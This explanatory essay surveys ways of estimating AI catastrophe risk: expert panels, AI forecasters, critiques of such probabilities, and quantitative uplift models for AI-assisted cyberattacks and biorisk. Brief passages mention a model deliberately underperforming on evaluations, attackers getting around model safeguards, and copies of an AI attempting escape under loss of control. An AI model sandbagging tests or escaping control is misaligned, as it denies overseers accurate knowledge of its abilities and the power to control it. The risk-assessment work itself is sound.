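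When the organizers asked about a somewhat less extreme outcome than existential catastrophe, the ratio between the two groups' medians fell more than it had after months of argument. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked them to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", in the wording quoted by Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. The median answer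 for the worst category was 5%. Across several versions of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

This question has no deadline and doesn't account for the possibility that human-level AI arrives very late or never. Someone could consistently answer 5% here and give a tiny probability for the same outcome by 2030. The "e.g." also leaves respondents to decide what else counts as extremely bad, and researchers might disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship qualifies.

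A smaller survey attracted press coverage in November 2026. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it "somewhat plausible", and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The 30.4% is a share of respondents, not a probability of disaster, and a respondent can find it very plausible that AI will pose a major risk while thinking disaster itself unlikely. On the long-run effects of AI, 48.5% expected something good and 9.7% something extremely negative.

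Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same survey favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. The survey had only 103 respondents, and we don't know how representative they are, so it is better evidence that many researchers are worried than of how large the risk is.

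### The LEAP panel and the MIT panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, usually called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute regularly surveys 339 selected experts from industry, universities and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty.

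Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute also asked for forecasts under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The conditional results, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, appear below beside the overall forecast.

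| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last row is the most relevant to superintelligence. The overall figure averages over scenarios in which nothing close to a superintelligence exists by 2030, which the panel considers likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in another round, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. The 0.3% figure is therefore not the experts' estimate for a scenario of rapid progress.

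The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. Saeri and colleagues collected the first answers in September 2025. In October and November, they showed the 272 experts how everyone had answered, along with the written reasons, and let them revise their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

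For each risk in their specialty, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With the safeguards, both averages fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

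### Why the two panels are so far apart

MIT's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%. The difference in forecast periods explains almost none of this gap. Both forecasts end in 2030, but LEAP's period is slightly shorter because its respondents answered about eight months later. At a constant rate, a full five years would raise their figure to about 0.33%.

The definition of catastrophe explains far more. MIT's level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and LEAP's at about 800 million deaths. We can check how much this matters because LEAP also had a question with a much lower threshold, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming that such an event happens, both groups gave about a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. For the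 experts, that implies

$$0.62 \times 0.25 \approx 15\%$$

by 2031. If the institute meant the one in four as an overall probability, the figure is 25%. The same panel thus goes from 0.3% to 15% or more when the threshold falls. These are medians, so multiplying them is only approximate.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than one of a million. But MIT's catastrophic level doesn't require deaths or financial losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* also lists the collapse of democracy, a breakdown of truth and trust, and a total surveillance state. An expert could also have added up small losses over the five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Five such years come to well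 over $100 billion. Only part of this is due to AI, but an expert who attributed most of it to AI could reach the catastrophic level without imagining any single disaster.

The estimates also assume different safeguards. LEAP's overall question includes whatever governments and companies will actually do to reduce the risk, while MIT's business-as-usual scenario assumes no new measures. MIT's highest figure falls by almost half when the experts assume pragmatic safeguards, so this difference might explain a factor of up to two in the gap between the estimates.

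The format of the MIT question may have pushed the answers up further. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, so one who had no idea how to divide them and split them evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Psychologists have found that people tend towards an even split among whatever categories a form offers. The highest MIT figures are close to 20%, which suggests this effect but doesn't prove it. People dividing 100 points are also unlikely to give any level a fraction of a point, such as 0.3.

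Saeri and colleagues then took the mean of the experts' answers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues' experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so the mean and the median are likely to differ most there. As the two-step example in the previous section showed, the mean is the right average for someone who treats the cases as possible worlds. But anyone comparing panels has to use the same average for both.

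The effect of who answered is harder to assess. MIT's researchers invited 826 people from a database and by referral, and 163 took part. Another 109 participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. All were specialists in AI's risks, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Specialists may know more about these risks, but they may also have entered the field because they were worried. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed eightfold in their estimates of extinction risk, which shows that the choice of respondents can greatly affect such estimates. The choice seems to matter less for smaller disasters, since LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts for the event with 50 deaths.

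These differences can account for the whole gap, though the published figures don't let us measure the effect of each. The difference in definition probably matters most, and the panels may not disagree much. Press coverage made them look further apart. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described MIT's result as a 20% chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does mass harm "that could kill millions". This omits the $100 billion criterion, which many of the experts may have based their estimates on.

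LEAP has also had wording problems. One early question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. The institute revised the report after readers pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues will be slow to recognize rapid progress would give different probabilities for the panel's judgment and for the progress itself.

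### Language models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. It reports the median answer of four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The first median probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is close to that of LEAP's experts, and the later figures are two to three times the experts' figures. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

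The forecast for the first twelve months was 0.01%. Nearly all of the risk before 2031 therefore falls after September 2027, at an average rate about 14 times that of the first year. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI capabilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of the model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

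Models can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, and the institute can ask them again after each new event. They would also make it easy to study how wording affects the answers. For example, a researcher could give the same model both LEAP's question and MIT's five levels of harm and see how much the answers differ.

The case for trusting AI models' probabilities rests on their forecasting record. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own set of forecasting questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported the same result for a system that combines a language model with news search and statistical corrections. On a harder set of questions, that system did worse than the consensus of prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone, so its forecasts contained some information that the markets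 lacked.

The median of four models is weaker evidence than the median of four independent experts. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them have presumably learned from text that includes the earlier surveys. They may agree with LEAP partly because its results were in that text. The ForecastBench questions also resolve soon, so they don't directly test how well the models forecast events in 2050 or 2100.

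### The case against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all of these figures are unfit for public policy. They start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. A forecaster can try to provide that justification in three ways.

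A forecaster can argue inductively, from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class, for the reasons given earlier in the comparison with other species and inventions.

A forecaster can deduce a probability from a theory, which works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI.

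Otherwise she can offer a subjective probability and ask people to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found ordinary speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Combining many such guesses doesn't help if the guessers share a bias. They may well share one, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

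A forecaster's track record could still justify trusting her judgment. The usual test is calibration, meaning that about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen. Scoring rules turn this into a number. The logarithmic score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such score can be used to identify someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two answer different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

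That number depends heavily on the setup. Most of it comes from luck, because one forecaster may simply get easier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1% of events that are very rare, and about 110,000 questions are enough. If every question is about such a rare event, the first forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0025 per question and the variance of the difference is also about 0.0025. For 95% confidence, the number of questions needed is then roughly

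$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.0025}{0.0025^2} \approx 1{,}100$$

A forecasting organization could run such a test, so exaggeration of rare risks can be detected if there are many rare events to ask about. The part of the argument that still holds is that these events are too unlike extinction from AI. Good results on a thousand questions about bank failures and earthquakes wouldn't show that someone can judge that risk.

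The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to avoid very low numbers. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will report something near the top of it. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say the score rewards her for reporting the mean of her range, which is the figure a decision should use anyway.

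### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether uncertainty also applies in the other direction, and said the policies should be good on balance if the risk is high too. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but that is a forecast about AI with no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

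They reply to such objections that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a serious argument against a ban on open models, but it has much less force against spending on vaccines or on testing new models, which restricts hardly anyone.

A second reply is that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a measure costs $C$ and would cut the probability $p$ of a catastrophe with loss $L$ by a fraction $r$. On expected cost alone, it is worth paying for if

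$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If the measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never written down a number. Refusing to estimate is therefore not neutral, but that doesn't make any particular estimate more accurate. A government can also have reasons for rejecting the measure that the formula leaves out, such as who would bear the cost.

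Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but object that these particular estimates have too little evidence behind them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, makes a more modest case for publishing them anyway. Experts and superforecasters may both be wrong, but publishing their figures lets people say where they disagree and why. The comparison of LEAP with MIT, for example, would have been impossible if the two groups had only said they were worried.

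Another reader asked which preventive efforts a forecast should take into account, a problem that better evidence wouldn't solve. A forecast of an asteroid strike should leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, because otherwise a low risk might persuade people that deflection is unnecessary. For AI, it is unclear what to leave out, since companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. LEAP's 0.3% already includes the effect of whatever safeguards the experts expect, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to adopt them.

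### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

LEAP's conditional forecasts help to separate the probability that AI progress will be rapid from the probability of catastrophe if it is. A long-range forecaster has to get both right. Short-range questions about benchmarks, investment and adoption test forecasts of rapid progress, but hardly anything that resolves in the next few years tests forecasts of whether rapid progress would lead to catastrophe.

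The experts' record is a reason to be cautious about their lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If that is right, the panel's overall forecast should move towards its own figures for the rapid scenario, from 0.3% to as much as 1% by 2030 and from 2% to as much as 5% by 2050. Even that considerable correction would leave the forecast far from Hubinger's estimate.

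Waiting won't help much in telling which forecasters are right. Suppose we think that a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and one who gives 0.3% are equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, our confidence in the first falls only from 50% to 47%, because she also gave a 90% chance that none would happen.

The superforecasters have shown skill on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, but there is limited evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. The institute hopes to measure whether it does as the many long-range forecasts also collected in the 2022 tournament resolve. Until then, a good short-range record suggests that a forecaster avoids common errors, such as ignoring base rates, but it is weak evidence that her estimate of 0.38% is better than someone else's 3%.

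### Choosing a method

Surveys and panels are alternatives to all the other methods described so far. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, first published in 2020. They graded each method on four criteria: how well it uses the limited evidence, how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful the results are for policy.

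The "doomsday argument" did worst on everything except ease of use. The argument is that we are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all the humans who will ever live, so the future population probably isn't enormously larger than the past one. Estimates from different versions range from less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. Beard and colleagues still see a role for it in choosing a starting probability, which matters more than usual when there is so little evidence to revise it with.

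They found no single best method, but recommended that researchers use the Delphi method and other structured elicitation more often. They also complained that people keep citing figures from poorly applied methods when better estimates exist. MIT's study used Delphi, as they recommended, but after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts still disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes. Delphi clears up misunderstandings and shields participants from pressure by famous colleagues, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

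Seth Baum, who had worked on the fault tree for superintelligence, replied to Beard and colleagues that the methods that are easiest to use generally give the poorest results. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. In the example with the break-even point of 0.2%, the measure is worthwhile under both LEAP's forecast of 0.3% and a forecast of 20%, so further work on the estimate is useful only if it might bring the risk below 0.2%. A measure that costs 20 times as much breaks even at 4%, so it is worthwhile under the 20% forecast but not under LEAP's.

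## Modelling how much AI adds to the risk of an attack

A company deciding whether to release a model may only need to know the uplift, which is the risk the AI system adds, rather than the total risk of a catastrophe. For misuse, uplift is easier to estimate than any probability about superintelligence, because there are records of attacks made without AI but none of a takeover by a superintelligence. Criminals broke into computers long before they had language models, and police forces, insurers and security companies recorded some of those attacks and what they cost. An expert can start from those records and judge how much AI adds to the risk.

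### From a scenario to a number

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, set out a way of estimating uplift in six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each kind of attack they multiply four factors:

$$R = N \times a \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the harm from a successful attack. The numbers in this example are invented.

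| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | about $32 million | 3.2 |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but together they more than triple the expected harm, adding about $22 million a year. Someone who tested only whether AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed would have predicted a rise of just $6 million, from $10 million to $16 million.

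The analyst first chooses which attacks to model by sorting attackers, targets and methods into types and combining them. SaferAI's example types for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps only the realistic ones, mostly those that have happened often. This favours familiar attacks. The researchers think that is acceptable for a twelve-month forecast, because wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. It would be harder to justify for a ten-year forecast.

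Next, the analyst breaks each scenario down into the four factors and divides the chance of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, much as in a fault tree. Suppose the 5% comes from four steps with chances of 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. If AI raised only the first to 80%, the total would rise to 8%. Help with a step that attackers already complete 90% of the time matters much less, because raising that chance to 100% would increase the total by only a ninth. Smaller steps make each question easier to answer, but they commit the analyst to one path when a real attacker might take another.

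In the third step, the analyst uses incident reports, statistics and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, and he disputed all three. But SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false, so the test only shows that a specialist can spot large errors when looking for them.

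The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that help to estimate the factors, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Trials that compare people working with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but they are expensive and each covers only the models available at the time. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, but only those that specialists respect, whose tasks resemble the attack, and that include many tasks the best models still fail.

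Experts then connect the benchmark to the attack by considering about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the factors for attackers whose AI can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. In the invented example, an expert might put the attackers' chance of success at 5.5% for the easiest task, then 6%, 7%, 8% and 10% for the hardest. When a new model appears, the analyst only has to find the hardest task it reliably solves and look up the estimate. The experts answer in two rounds with a discussion in between, a variant of the Delphi method. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

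SaferAI combines the answers using a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that point to it. The benchmark score points to the factors, and each step of the attack points to the next. SaferAI then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor from an expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. All the values in one run come from the same expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the whole run reflects it. The result is a distribution of expected harm rather than a single figure.

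Multiplying the best guesses would give a different answer. Experts tend to report the value they find most likely, which can be far below the mean if the range extends a long way upwards. For quantities with no natural maximum, the method uses a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is now the lowest possible value, $b$ the highest and $m$ the most likely. If the harm from a successful attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $6.5 million, the mean is $1.83 million.

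The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Suppose the average of $1.1 million comes from attacks of which 999 in 1,000 cost $100,000 and one costs $1 billion. With about 29 successful attacks a year, a normal year costs roughly $3 million, and about one year in 35 includes the billion-dollar attack. The expected annual harm of $32 million is far from the harm in either kind of year. The method has a serious gap for catastrophes. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses, and they recommend modelling these separately.

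### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attackers range from amateurs who defraud small firms by email to the most capable states, and the harm is always measured in dollars. They chose two cybersecurity benchmarks from two dozen. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

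Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which the attacker locks the company's data until it pays. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert per round, for ten factors with five tasks each. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five security experts. A human specialist checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

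With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. With a hypothetical AI that can solve every task on both benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher still.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that today's tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the harm is most likely $1 million but could reach $6.5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.4 million, the mean falls from $1.83 million to $1.1 million. The model then shows AI reducing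 the harm, even though the expert's best guess rose.

The result for email fraud has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer that ability from how well it solves technical puzzles. Language models may well be good at writing fraudulent emails, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence that they are.

### What drove the uplift

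Murray and colleagues also asked how much each factor contributed. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit among the members of a team by averaging what each adds over every order in which the team could have formed. For factors that are multiplied together, this amounts to comparing logarithms. In the invented example, the chance of success accounts for

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 3.168} \approx 41\%$$

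of the increase. The number of attempts accounts for 35%, the number of attackers for 16% and the harm per success for 8%.

None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of getting caught and the limits of attackers' equipment. AI seems to increase both the quantity and quality of attacks, although most of the evidence comes from one language model's estimates.

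Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies, so we can compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the total uplift was in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates were right, but if the humans' were, the other eight models probably understate the uplift.

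The human experts also disagreed a lot with each other, more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Their combined distribution for total harm was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

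The human experts' finding that harm rises with AI capability is also less informative than it looks. The experts saw all the tasks for a factor together, so few people in their position would say that an AI that solves harder problems is less useful to an attacker. Only the size of the increase could have been surprising, and it is also the most uncertain part of the finding.

### When the benchmark runs out

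Benchmark scores can be used to estimate harm only while they distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. By September 2026, Jackson and colleagues were describing saturation, where the best models solve nearly every task, as a growing problem for AI evaluation.

In the invented example, the expert gave a 10% chance of success for the hardest task. Every model that solves that task gets 10%, even if it could do far more. The estimate then stops rising even if the danger doesn't, so it is at best a lower bound. An analyst could extend the line beyond the hardest task, but she would be extrapolating from the estimates on which the experts disagreed most. The "saturated" results of Murray and colleagues therefore show the risk at the top of their scale, which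 should not be read as a worst case.

In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. One of the modellers replied that relying on only two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. The team was adding other indicators, including incident reports and "cyber ranges" (simulated networks where an AI has to carry out a whole attack).

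The critic also suspected it would be better to describe the actual model to experts in detail and ask them how likely an attacker is to succeed with it. The experts would then not have to infer this from the model's performance on puzzles, and they could consider evidence that no benchmark covers. But they would have to meet again for each new model, and they couldn't say much about a model that doesn't exist yet. The benchmark approach allows forecasts about future models, as long as the benchmark's scale extends far enough to cover them.

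The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to establish. Murray and colleagues built theirs from data that mostly predate widespread use of AI by criminals. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks that involved no AI to become harder to identify, because attackers will use AI in ways that leave no visible trace. Estimates of uplift may then depend on controlled trials with recruited participants.

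### Networks and bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which shares some authors with the September workshop paper, proposed a different Bayesian network earlier in 2026. This network represents the wider system, including the defenders, whereas SaferAI's networks follow one attack at a time. It is meant to determine whether a threat has crossed a level at which a company or government should act, for instance by pausing a release.

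Suppose 70% of targets have a certain security measure. An attempt succeeds 5% of the time against them and 15% of the time against the rest, so the overall chance is

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 15\% = 8\%$$

If a new rule raised the share of protected targets to 90%, the chance would fall to 6%. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. After a successful attack, the probability that the target lacked the measure rises from 30% to $4.5/8$, or 56%. SaferAI's simplified networks can't be used this way in general, because the experts estimate each step only on the assumption that the previous one succeeded.

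The number of probabilities a model needs grows quickly as detail is added. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others of the same kind needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Someone has to estimate all of them, usually without data.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of from known attacks. They go through its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these they consider both what could happen if the system is good at something and what could happen if it is bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system. For the likelihood they suggest

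$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

and they place the result in a wide band instead of giving an exact figure. Combining it with the severity gives one of ten risk levels.

This systematic search can find hazards that a list of past attacks would miss, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands are also less misleading than a precise figure when the evidence is poor. But a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band, so SaferAI's approach is better for comparing safeguards, provided that its numbers reflect the actual risk.

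### Worms, epidemics and safeguards

A simpler approach is to ask experts for the risk with and without a particular AI capability, and leave out the steps in between. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) did this for worms, which are programs that spread on their own between computers. The experts' median estimate of the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. Their median estimate of the expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

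The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for biology in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The table shows the median expert's answers and the ten-year risk each implies if the yearly risk stays constant.

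| Assumption | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards were protections on the AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. On these figures, they would remove more than 90% of the uplift. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so we can't credit the whole reduction to making AI safer.

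Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but tests then showed that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it. If their estimate applies to o3, the yearly risk was already 1.5% unless safeguards reduced it. But the experts may have pictured an AI of the 2030s that could also do many other things, in which case 1.5% is too high for o3. Cybench has the same problem, because a test result represents a whole set of abilities, and that set may have changed by the time a model passes.

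SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, because people still find ways around the safeguards of even the best models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. In the invented example, a 50% chance would cut the uplift from about $22 million to about $11 million. The factor has to apply to the uplift, not the total, because safeguards on an AI model don't stop attacks that can be carried out without the model.

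### Validation, correlation and feedback

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found that validation was one of the least developed areas. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened.

Researchers can still check parts of a model, for instance by predicting the result of an uplift trial before it takes place. SaferAI's ransomware model also predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to notice a rise that large. But the rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI capability, because AI models keep improving while people count the attacks.

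When there are no outcomes to compare a model's results with, analysts can test how sensitive the results are to each input and build several models with different structures. If the models disagree about the total risk but all rank one safeguard above another, that may be enough to choose between the safeguards. This agreement is weaker evidence if all the models share an assumption, which is likely when the same few specialists supply the estimates. Using experts simulated by AI makes this problem worse, because their estimates come from the same kind of system that the analysts are assessing.

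Most models also treat correlated factors as independent. As with Carlsmith's premises, this tends to understate the mean when the factors rise and fall together. For example, more attackers will probably try when success is likely. Modelling every correlation isn't practical, though, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its score will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the probability of this would outweigh any other input if it were included in the risk model.

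Defenders also respond to attacks. If companies improved their security in response to the rise in successful attacks, and the chance of success fell from 8% to 6%, the expected harm with AI would be about $24 million instead of $32 million. The lower chance of success might then discourage some attackers, or encourage them to find new methods. An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent this feedback loop, because its arrows can't form a cycle. An analyst can give each variable a date, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences, but this multiplies the number of variables. Murray and colleagues left such responses out of their first models because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Their estimates of harm are therefore too high if defenders catch up within the year.

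### What carries over to loss of control

SaferAI's researchers believe their method also works for loss of control, since this too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. Some of the method does apply, because an analyst can list what would have to happen before people lose control of a system, ask experts about each step and simulate the result. Wisakanto and colleagues' search seems particularly useful here because it doesn't need to start from past attacks.

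Loss of control has no baseline, however, as the researchers note. A ratio such as 3.2 has no meaning when the risk without AI is zero, so the experts have to estimate the absolute risk, which is harder than the comparison they could make for misuse. Modellers of cyberattacks can take a standard list of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control.

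The number of attempts also means something different for AI, because copies of one model may all behave alike, whereas human attackers decide separately. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and expects one escape attempt per year. That could mean one copy tries each year, or it could mean a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 try together. The formula gives both cases the same expected number of attempts, but operators could probably handle the first far more easily.

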